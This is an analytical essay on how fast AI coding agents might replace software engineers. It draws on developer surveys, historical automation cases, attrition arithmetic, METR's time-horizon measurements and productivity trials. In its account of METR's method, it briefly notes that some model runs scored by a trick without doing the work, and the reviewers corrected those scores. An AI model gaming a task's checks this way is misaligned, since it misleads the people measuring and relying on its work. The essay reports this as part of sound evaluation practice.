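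Comparisons over time also need care because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It stopped asking only about AI used in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, which brings in more firms (Federal Reserve, 2026). Under the old wording, Allen calculates, the adoption rate had grown by 68 per cent in the year to September 2025, from a low base. Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. TechInformed reports a Bureau of Economic Analysis comparison in which businesses in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14 per cent. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI six months later, and just over 21 per cent were.

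These surveys count a dental clinic and a bank as one firm each, so they are a poor guide to AI use among programmers. Developers have adopted AI far faster than businesses in general. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) draws on the company's mid-2026 survey of professional developers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) cover more than 30,000 users of its question-and-answer site. The figures fall steadily as the questions move from having a tool to relying on it.

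| What developers report in 2026 | Share | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Use a coding agent at work at least weekly | 90% | JetBrains |
| Use one daily | 68% | JetBrains |
| Belong to the group that writes code mostly with agents | 31% | JetBrains Research |
| Use AI to release, run or troubleshoot live systems (AI users only) | 20% | Stack Overflow |
| Trust AI with many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% | Stack Overflow |

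Agents write an average of 84 per cent of the code for developers who rely on them, but 23 per cent of developers still write about three-quarters of their code by hand. Developers who mainly use C or C++, the languages behind much of the software in operating systems and physical devices, write 38 per cent by hand on average. Nearly half of Stack Overflow's respondents trust AI's output when they can easily verify it, which fits Mechanize's view that AI advances first where checking is easy.

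Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found that 40 per cent of developers used agents every day in April, while JetBrains found 68 per cent between May and July. Growth can hardly explain so large a gap in so short a time. Neither sample is ideal. JetBrains sells coding tools, including an agent, though it reweights its answers to resemble the world's developers. Stack Overflow's respondents volunteer and, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026), may not represent developers worldwide. *Agentic Much?* (2026), which looked for traces of agents in GitHub projects instead of asking people, estimated that 22 to 29 per cent of projects had adopted them by 21 February 2026. According to the paper, this estimate is more likely too low than too high. Most developers now use agents, and a sizeable minority rely on them for most of their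 coding, but few hand over the work of running live systems.

### The case for a much faster spread

The same surveys can support the opposite conclusion, because adoption has been unusually fast compared with earlier technologies. According to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of respondents using AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 62 per cent in 2024 and 79 per cent in 2025. Daily use of agents at work rose from 14 per cent in the 2025 survey to 37 per cent in April 2026. Between January and the middle of 2026, the share of professional developers using Claude Code rose from 18 to 39 per cent, and the share using OpenAI's Codex rose from 3 to 16 per cent.

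Coding agents spread quickly because they need no new building or machine. Programmers already work on text files at a computer, and anyone with a credit card can start in an afternoon. Developers also switch tools easily. GitHub Copilot led the market until recently, but its share fell from 29 to 21 per cent in a year. More importantly, a company has to go through much of the approval and reorganisation only once, and after that a better model arrives as an update. If a future model can do most of an engineer's job, it could within weeks reach every company that already has an agent. The slow spread of the past few years would then be a poor guide to how quickly the last step happens.

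Start-ups can avoid many of the barriers. A company founded this year has no undocumented code, approval committee or existing engineers to dismiss. In the 2026 Stack Overflow survey, 10.5 per cent of respondents worked in one-person organisations, up from 3.9 per cent a year before, and Stack Overflow suggests that agents make it easier to work alone. The increase is hard to interpret, because the share calling themselves freelance, contract or self-employed stayed about the same.

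A start-up has to persuade customers to move. A dental chain, for example, may have years of patient records in its old booking system, receptionists who know the system's quirks and perhaps a contract with two years left. New companies will therefore probably replace old ones sooner in photo editing than in hospital software. When customers move, the old company's engineers lose their jobs even if their employer never adopted AI agents.

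### Telephone exchanges, electric factories and COBOL

A single company can take decades to automate one job. Inventors had an automatic telephone switch by the end of the 1880s, but AT&T, which ran most of the US network, began replacing its operators only in the late 1910s and finished in 1978. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) attributes the delay to how much of the company depended on the operators, who at one time made up more than half of its workforce. AT&T had built its equipment and procedures around the manual switchboard and had to change them before machines could take over. Automation was also profitable only in large markets until costs fell.

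But the change was abrupt for the operators in any one city, because the company switched over a whole exchange at a time. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), the same two economists compare cities that switched at different dates between 1920 and 1940, when AT&T mechanised more than half of the network. Most of the operators' jobs disappeared. Later cohorts of young women found work at about the same rate as before, in offices, restaurants and other services. But women who were operators when their city switched were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid occupations or not working. A transition that appears gradual in national statistics can therefore still do serious harm to people already in the job.

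US factories electrified slowly. The economic historian Paul David (1990) notes in *The Dynamo and the Computer* that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of their mechanical power in 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations, and took roughly another two decades to reach half. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the overhead shafts and belts, which saved little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the floor to suit the work, often in a new single-storey building. Owners of sound old factories had little reason to tear them down, so growing industries that were building new plants changed first.

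Companies that hand agents to their existing teams and keep every meeting and approval step are doing something like the one-motor conversion. The comparison favours start-ups, which correspond to the new factories. Restructuring a software team is painful but much cheaper than building a factory, so forty years is a generous upper estimate for software.

Many organizations still rely on COBOL systems as the programmers who know them best retire. Programmers have written business software in the language since 1959, and Reuters estimated in 2017 that 220 billion lines were still in use, much of it in banks and governments. In April 2020, when the pandemic flooded New Jersey with unemployment claims, the state's governor appealed publicly for volunteers who knew COBOL. Replacing these systems is possible but expensive. Commonwealth Bank of Australia spent five years and more than a billion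 Australian dollars replacing its core banking system.

For decades, employers kept the old code and paid for scarce specialists, often by bringing back retired ones. AI agents weaken the case for doing this again, because they can read COBOL and draft an explanation of what it does. Retirement could speed up automation where the last specialist has left, because the employer has a strong reason to try an agent and no specialist's job is at risk.

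### The arithmetic of attrition

Attrition means that a workforce shrinks because employers don't replace the people who leave. If a share *r* of workers leaves for good each year and nobody joins, half remain after

ln 2 / −ln(1 − *r*)

years. With 3 per cent leaving each year, that is about 23 years, and with 6 per cent it is about 11.

An occupation can stop growing while employers are still hiring. Suppose they normally hire 8 per cent of the workforce each year while 6 per cent leaves, so the occupation grows by 2 per cent. If they cut hiring by 29 per cent, new hires fall to about 5.7 per cent of the workforce and the occupation shrinks by 0.3 per cent a year. Almost all of the change falls on people trying to enter the occupation rather than those already in it.

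Official figures allow a more realistic calculation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as occupational separations people who leave the labour force, by retiring or otherwise, and people who move to a different occupation, but not those who only change employers. The Bureau's projections, as WageDex reprints them, give 95,300 openings a year for software developers between 2025 and 2035. Growth accounts for about 17,500 of them, so about 77,800 replace people who leave. The Bureau projects that employment will rise from 1,717,800 to 1,892,600, and dividing the yearly leavers by the average of the two gives a separation rate of 4.3 per cent a year. If nobody joined the occupation, it would shrink by half in about 16 years at that rate.

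The table shows smaller cuts in the number of newcomers. It assumes that 4.3 per cent of developers leave every year and that 95,300 newcomers, less the cut, join every year.

| Cut in newcomers | Change in the number of developers after ten years |
|---|---|
| None | +10% |
| 22% | 0% |
| 29% | −3% |
| 50% | −13% |
| 100% | −36% |

Halving the number of new entrants would keep nearly half a million people out of the occupation over the decade but reduce total employment by only about an eighth, so anyone watching that total would notice the change late.

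Retirement plays only a small part in this because software developers are relatively young. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation and age*, their median age in 2024 was 38.8, compared with 42.2 for all workers. Only 13 per cent were 55 or over, against 23 per cent of all workers. If everyone retired at 65 and nobody left earlier, retirement would remove about 1.3 per cent of developers a year over the next decade, less than a third of the official separation rate. Half of the 2024 developers would still be working in 2049. Computer programmers, a much smaller group, are older, with a median age of 43.0 and 22 per cent aged 55 or over, so retirement would reduce their numbers faster.

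Most attrition must therefore come from people who change careers or stop work early. The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its rates on past behaviour, which could change. If AI lowers programmers' pay or makes the job less pleasant, more will leave. If AI disrupts other office jobs at the same time, as the founders of Mechanize expect, they will have fewer jobs to move to.

A single employer can shrink much faster than the occupation, because it also loses people to other employers. US employers lost an average of 3.3 per cent of their workers a month in 2025, or about 40 per cent over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average total separations rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted*. That figure includes layoffs and high-turnover businesses such as restaurants and shops, so software teams probably lose far fewer. But even a team that lost 12 per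 cent a year and hired no replacements would halve in five to six years without dismissing anyone.

If every company froze hiring at once, each would shrink more slowly than it had planned. Lightcast's *Are workers changing their career strategy because of AI?* finds that one in two software engineers who change jobs move into another software engineering role. Those moves would stop, so fewer people would resign. Something similar may have begun across the economy, where the monthly separation rate fell from 3.9 per cent in 2022 to 3.3 per cent in 2024.

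### New cohorts and missing juniors

Rodrigo Adão, Martin Beraja and Nitya Pandalai-Nayar argue in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* that how quickly an economy adjusts to a new technology depends on how different the newly valuable skills are from those workers already have. If the skills are similar, experienced workers switch to the new work and the economy adjusts quickly, but if they are very different, older workers mostly stay where they are and the economy adjusts only as young people train for the new work. In an earlier, 2020 version of the research, they found that recent technologies favouring cognitive skills had raised employment in cognitive jobs strongly among the young but not among the old.

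By this reasoning, software engineers should be quick to adopt agents. Directing an agent and checking its work uses much of what senior engineers already know, and JetBrains Research found them more willing than juniors to hand over their coding. Moving out of software would be slower and more unequal, because a student can choose a different degree much more easily than a fifty-year-old database specialist can become a nurse.

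But a transition that works through new cohorts also determines who will be experienced later. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026), a newsletter article, cites the consulting firm Bain as reporting that junior engineers fell from a third of software teams to under a fifth. It also cites a PwC survey in which 49 per cent of chief executives expected AI to reduce junior hiring over three years, while only 12 per cent expected it to reduce senior hiring. Both firms sell advice about AI, and the PwC survey covers all industries and measures only expectations.

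Whether this produces a shortage depends on how long a junior takes to become senior and how fast demand for seniors grows. If 67 of every 100 engineers are senior and 4.3 per cent of seniors leave the occupation each year, the industry needs about three new seniors a year. If the other 33 are juniors who take five years to train, about 6.6 become senior each year, which is more than enough. With only 20 juniors, four become senior each year, which still covers the departures. If training takes eight years, those 20 juniors supply only 2.5 seniors a year, and a shortage slowly develops. If demand for seniors also grows by 5 per cent a year, the industry needs more than six new seniors a year, and 20 juniors fall well short with either training time. So the shortage that many engineers warn about is far from certain at the levels Bain reports, but it becomes likely if AI raises demand for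 senior engineers, as theories of bottleneck work predict.

If companies cut junior hiring in 2026, the supply of senior engineers would start to shrink around 2031. Nobody would notice at first, because juniors hired in earlier years would keep moving up. Each employer also has a reason to leave training to others, since it can pay a junior through years of slow work and then lose the trained engineer to a company offering a slightly higher salary. If agents take over the small changes that once made juniors worth paying, fewer companies will think training them is worthwhile.

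AI might reach senior level before a shortage of experienced engineers develops. On the AI Futures Project's dates, a leading AI company would automate its coding by about 2030, and employers might never need the engineers they didn't train. On Ege Erdil's 2045 date, employers that stopped training in 2026 could spend more than a decade competing for a shrinking group of experienced people. A company can't know which date is right, but training some juniors is cheap compared with the risk of running a payments system that nobody understands. AI may also shorten the training. DX reports that assistants and agents help new engineers get started sooner, although judging whether a feature should exist takes far more experience than delivering a first useful change.

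### When attrition would give way to layoffs

Attrition can absorb a fall in the need for developers only if the fall is slow enough. If customers buy 10 per cent more software each year and each developer's output rises by 15 per cent, the number of developers needed falls by about 4.3 per cent a year (1.10/1.15 ≈ 0.957), which equals the official separation rate. Employers could then avoid layoffs by hiring nobody from outside the occupation. If output per developer rose by 30 per cent instead, the number needed would fall by 15 per cent a year, and employers would have to lay off roughly a tenth of their developers every year.

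Growth in software sales matters as much as AI. If sales stopped growing, a productivity gain of 4.5 per cent a year would use up the whole allowance. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate a 24 per cent rise in merged code changes among users of coding agents at Microsoft. That would be several times the 4.5 per cent needed, if all of it became finished software that replaced other work.

Competition could also speed up the transition. A profitable company with loyal customers can wait for its engineers to retire, but one that loses customers to a rival charging a third of the price can't. Recessions have a similar effect. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* that most of the routine jobs lost in the United States since the 1980s disappeared in and around recessions and did not return. A company may know for years that it could manage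 with fewer engineers and act only when its revenue falls. Spending on AI agents adds to the pressure, because a company may cut its salary budget to pay for them.

Most US employers can legally dismiss staff at short notice, while many European employers must consult employee representatives and show a valid reason. The same improvement in AI would therefore probably lead to layoffs sooner in the United States than in Germany.

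So far, executives have cut jobs more slowly than they expected. Rike and Buchanan report that 32 per cent of respondents to a McKinsey survey of companies in many industries expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. When McKinsey asked again a year later, 14 per cent said it had done so, and about two-thirds said AI had caused little or no change in total employment. In the same follow-up survey, 39 per cent expected a reduction in the following year.

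## Can AI do the whole job? Evidence from tests

How quickly employers reorganise matters only once AI can do an engineer's work. The best-known measure of progress towards that is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. In METR's latest measurements, leading models reach about a working week on tasks whose results a program can mostly check. They do clearly worse on tasks whose results people have to judge.

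### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's researchers introduced task length as a measure of AI agents' ability in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing many actions together than performing any single one.

They start with a suite of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks in 79 families, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task consists of written instructions, such as "train this classifier", and a program that marks the result as a success or failure.

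METR then pays skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. Usually about four people try each one. METR takes the geometric mean of only the successful times, so if three engineers need one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For 29 per cent of the tasks, METR has no usable timings and uses an expert's estimate instead.

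Next, the AI tries every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six separate runs per task, each with limits on time and on how much text the model may process. Reviewers look for runs where the model scored by a trick instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If *p* is the chance that the model succeeds and *t* is the human time, the curve is

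ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*.

A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is 2^(α/β). The formula does not include the time the AI takes. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people.

A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks that take people about the same time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learns which tasks a model completes reliably can therefore get more out of it than its horizon implies.

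### How long a task an employer could hand over unchecked

A company that wants to do without engineers needs success rates far above 50 per cent. METR publishes 80 per cent horizons but not 99 per cent ones, because measuring those would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A 99 per cent horizon can be calculated from the fitted curve, but it depends heavily on the curve's shape.

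The table is for a model with a 40-hour horizon. The first column of task lengths uses METR's type of curve, with β set to 0.6 for illustration. The second uses a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each hour's worth of work.

| Success rate | Task length, METR's type of curve | Task length, constant risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 8 hours | 13 hours |
| 95% | 80 minutes | 3 hours |
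| 99% | 12 minutes | 35 minutes |

On either assumption, a model that succeeds on half of week-long tasks can reach 95 per cent reliability only on tasks that take a small part of a day. A company can compensate by running the agent several times and keeping the best result, but only if it can tell which result is best.

Nobody knows which column is more accurate for long tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyses METR's data, leaves open whether long tasks begin the same way short ones do. If the first hour of a week-long task is mostly planning, a mistake in that hour can ruin the other 39, and the risk of failure is not constant over the task. The same question applies to Cotra's argument that long projects break down into short ones.

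### Why an eight-hour horizon is not an employee's day

METR gives three reasons why a model with an eight-hour horizon can't do a professional's daily work.

METR times people who are new to the task. Suppose the dental booking system sends every reminder an hour late, and a contractor who has never seen the code takes eight hours to find out why. The engineer who wrote the reminder feature might need one. A model that matches the contractor is then doing work that would take the engineer an hour. METR compares its times with those of a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks they probably overstate how long an expert who does similar work every day would take.

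The tasks also come from only a few fields. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. This limitation matters less for coding than for the calls with the clinics.

The third reason is the most relevant to software engineers. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. In METR's original study, agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks.

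METR also excludes work that splits easily into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task, not a thousand-hour one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. In that respect, the tasks are closer to real engineering than most benchmarks.

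### The update of November 2026

By early 2026 the test was nearly too easy for the best models. METR can locate the 50 per cent point only if it has enough tasks that a model sometimes fails, and most of its tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". The shortage of hard tasks is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was so wide. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

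On 20 November METR published results from a new suite of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*.

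The length of tasks AI can finish has continued to grow exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is more than the 24 hours Cotra predicted in January for the end of the year, but less than the 100 hours or more she predicted in March.

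A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. METR's earlier *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated slower growth, with a doubling time of 196 days (3.6-fold a year) for the whole trend and 131 days (6.9-fold a year) since 2023. The estimates use different task suites, so part of the apparent acceleration could come from the change of tasks.

The update also included two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none clearly useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

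Designing an evaluation is a fairly good proxy for the part of an engineer's job that involves deciding what to build. The designer has to work out what colleagues need to know, what would count as evidence and which obvious ideas aren't worth pursuing, much as the booking company has to work out which features the clinics would use. It is hard to judge how bad the models' result is without knowing how often researchers' own first proposals would pass, since people discard many of their ideas too. Scoring philosophical arguments is much less like software engineering, though code reviewers also have to judge work that has no answer key.

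Sayash Kapoor, whose essay with Narayanan predicts that people will still do the deciding and delivering, welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results. The results fit his view, but they fit equally well with Mechanize's view that AI will acquire these skills late because they are hard to train.

### Which criticisms of the horizon hold up

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalyzed METR's data for the 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise along a flexible curve and allowed for a model's tendency to get similar results on tasks in the same family. They compared the methods by repeatedly fitting each one to four-fifths of the data and testing its predictions on the rest.

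Their model predicted better, and it showed that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, so some of the early progress on METR's chart was smaller than it looked.

This has little effect on the recent figures, because today's models have horizons far beyond 30 minutes and the relation is close to a straight line above that. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. But nobody has shown that the line stays straight for tasks of hundreds of hours. If such tasks turn out to be strings of loosely connected parts, there could be another flat stretch, where horizons would rise quickly without AI becoming much more capable. If the parts depend closely on each other, each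 doubling could become harder than the last.

The human completion times are the other weak point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between engineers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

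A factor of 2.3 in either direction turns a 40-hour horizon into a range of 17 to 92 hours. That is wide for a company choosing what to delegate today, but it is less important for forecasting, because at the current pace models' horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months.

An error that overstates the length of every task by the same factor raises the whole chart without changing its slope, so it doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length would. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, but could not test this without more data. If so, those tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical engineer, and horizons have been growing faster than METR's chart shows. The longest tasks in the new suite probably rely more on estimated human times than those in the old suite did, so this kind of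 error deserves more attention now than in 2025.

*WeirdML time horizons*, a rougher measurement based on a separate set of machine-learning problems, found a pace similar to METR's, with horizons doubling every 4.8 months (95 per cent interval 3.8 to 5.8). Its horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 4 minutes and 12 hours in METR's figures. The human times in the WeirdML study are guesses by AI models, because its author couldn't afford to pay people, and this may explain some of the difference between the two sets of horizons.

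Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Calling progress exponential, or one model a bigger leap than another, requires a scale on which each step stands for the same amount of improvement, as a degree does on a thermometer. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes shows that human time does not have it everywhere. The objection counts against claims about how fast AI is improving in general. It counts less against a claim such as "this model completes half of the tasks that take a contractor a week", which is about the tasks themselves and is useful to an employer without a general scale.

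AI has been getting steadily and rapidly better at long, checkable software tasks, though any single estimate of how long a task it can complete could be wrong by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI found acceleration only in measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks without such checks.

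### When people grade the work

SWE-bench counts a software bug as fixed when the project's automated tests pass, but a note METR published in March 2026 shows that the projects' maintainers would reject many of the changes that pass. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short news summary, puts the rejected share at half and attributes the rejections to poor code quality and breaches of the projects' conventions.

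If that share held for the best model of mid-2025, which scored 74.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have produced acceptable fixes for about 37 per cent of the tasks. A rejected change still has some value, because maintainers also send back work by people, who then revise it. But an engineer has to read the change and explain what is wrong with it, and the benchmark score leaves out that work.

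These failures also accumulate. The booking company might never notice one feature that ignores its usual way of handling time zones, but with fifty such features, it would have to make fifty separate repairs every time the clocks changed.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on work done by its own staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graders marked the results by hand. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent of the standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre.

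A longer time horizon would not obviously fix the faults seen in the research tasks. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters a great deal for software, because the plan to have AI review code and Mechanize's plan to have AI grade training tasks both depend on a model recognising work better than its own.

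Epoch's staff do research, so the test is better evidence about professional work in general than about software. A score of 82 per cent also doesn't mean that the AI has done 82 per cent of the job. If a report has the right numbers but the wrong headline, a senior colleague may have to go through all of it again.

The gap between two models that tie on benchmarks suggests that general scores are a poor guide to performance in any particular job. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) give another example in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks, made with 14 specialist partners, in eleven fields including chip design, law and software engineering. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but they describe it as "bad at" software engineering.

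Naam's comparison of benchmark horizons with AI companies' internal work supports the same conclusion. His largest gap, more than a hundredfold, comes from comparing the best model from any company with models at OpenAI and Google. When he compares the two companies' models with their own benchmark results, the gap at 80 per cent reliability is still 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. A benchmark task that should take a newcomer eight hours would correspond to about 15 minutes of the work that OpenAI's staff hand over to AI.

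### Large systems and old systems

AI has improved very quickly on tests of how large a programming job it can complete. Epoch AI and METR built MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must reimplement an existing program. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which Epoch thought would take an engineer weeks. The benchmark was already partly obsolete while its designers were still working on it.

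In MirrorCode, as in the emulator test that Mechanize set, the AI can check its work against a working original. An engineer who takes over a ten-year-old booking system also has a working program, but its behaviour is a mixture of what customers want, what they tolerate and what nobody has noticed. An exact copy would therefore keep faults such as late reminders.

A system's age adds difficulties beyond those of its size. The agent has to deal with the consequences of its own earlier choices, including those that looked harmless at the time. It has to change the system while clinics are using it, and find out about rules that nobody wrote down, such as the promise about the orthodontist's patients. A benchmark that ends when the code passes its tests doesn't measure any of this. The closest published evidence comes from OpenAI, whose agents failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks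 on its own systems for running models. Those systems are large and in constant use, though much younger than a bank's.

### What AI does reliably, and how fast the rest is changing

AI reliably writes code when someone has specified the result and a program can check it. The best models can probably complete tasks that would take a newcomer about an hour, with few failures, and much longer tasks if someone can recognise a failure and start again. In the dental example, that includes most of the coding, writing tests for agreed behaviour, and much of the search for the clock fault, because the engineer can confirm the repair by checking the next morning's reminders.

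AI cannot yet reliably produce changes that maintainers will accept without corrections, choose which of several reasonable things to build, or judge the quality of finished work, including its own. There is also no good evidence that it can maintain a system for months. It can help with all of these tasks, and a developer who uses it well may delegate a large share of each, but the test results are evidence against leaving it to do them unsupervised.

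The rate of progress is known for checkable tasks but not for judgement. If the horizon on checkable tasks kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months. On judgement, METR's new tests and Epoch's grading are mostly first measurements, and a first measurement can't show how fast AI is improving. Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work widened between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend. But four months is a short period, and staff may also have been giving better agents messier work, which would hold the internal figure down even as the agents improved.

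There is some reason to expect AI to improve at work that requires judgement too. The Claude models' result on the data-centre analysis shows that AI can reach a contractor's level on at least some work that needs a human grader, and AI companies are buying training tasks that have no simple answer key. But applying the 3.6-month doubling time to the whole job assumes that AI is improving as fast on the unmeasured part as on the measured part. The tests so far neither support nor refute that assumption.

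### A test that would settle the question

Even a time horizon of a full year would not show that AI can do the whole job if METR's program still did the scoring. A decisive test would give agents a real system with real customers, who would make requests in their own words. It would run for at least a year, so that the agents had to deal with the consequences of their early decisions. Reviewers who didn't know who had done the work would judge the result, and customers would decide whether they had got what they needed.

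The most useful test would compare agents working alone with the same agents working with an experienced engineer. Comparing agents with unaided people would be less informative, since few companies will have unaided engineers by then. If the team with the engineer produced better software, had fewer failures or kept more customers, the engineer would still be adding something, and the size of the difference would show how much an employer should pay for it. If the two did equally well across many kinds of system, agents would be close to being able to do the whole job.

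Showing that agents are highly reliable would take tests on many systems. Ruling out a true success rate of 80 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence takes 14 straight successes, because agents with that rate would succeed 13 times in a row more than one time in twenty. Ruling out a rate of 95 per cent takes 59, and ruling out 99 per cent takes 299. No research group could run 299 booking companies for a year, so for high-stakes software the evidence will have to come from the failure records of companies that have already let their agents work alone.

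A cheaper test could give an early answer within weeks. Researchers could take a company's private code as it stood two years ago, give an agent the requests that followed in the order they arrived, and ask the engineers who know the system whether they would rather maintain the agent's version or their own. The code would have to be private because a model may have seen a public project's later history in training. The test would miss the different requests that real customers would have made in response to the agent's version. But if engineers regularly preferred their own version, that would be strong evidence that AI still couldn't do the whole job.

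## Does faster coding produce more finished software?

AI that can't do an engineer's whole job may still help engineers finish more software. This is hard to measure because developers can feel faster without being faster, and a company can write more code without completing more features. In the studies so far, the gain shrinks at nearly every step from developers' impressions of their own speed to the company's finished work.

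### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

The best-known early experiment found that AI made experienced developers slower. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 developers, who listed real tasks in open-source projects they already worked on. On average, the developers had five years' experience with their project, which had about 1.1 million lines of code. The researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers defined the tasks before learning whether they could use AI, so those using it could not improve the result by writing longer code or splitting one task into several.

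Developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Economists had predicted a 39 per cent reduction, and machine-learning experts 38 per cent.

These results are weak evidence about today's tools, which are much more capable. The setting was also unfavourable to AI, because the developers knew their code very well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of them had used Cursor before. But the developers had just spent weeks timing their own work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped, which is a reason to doubt anyone's self-reported speedups.

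### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18 per cent for the returning developers, with a confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. For the new developers, it estimated a 4 per cent reduction, with an interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

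METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they feared the coin toss would make them work without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty.

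Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI reduces seven of them to 1.9 hours and the other three to 12 minutes, which saves about 30 per cent of the total time. If the developer submits only the first seven to an experiment, the measured saving is 5 per cent.

METR's lower pay, $50 an hour instead of the original $150, may also have put people off. Agents made tasks harder to time, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

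*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and gives a rough estimate of how much the missing tasks matter. AI saved 6 per cent of developers' time overall, and 12 per cent on tasks where the developer had expected it to save at least an hour. The developer who gained most saved 25 per cent. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the top of the observed range. This raised the overall saving to 20 per cent, which would make developers 1.25 times as fast. The adjustment can't account for gains larger than any in the data, such as a task that shrinks from twenty hours to two.

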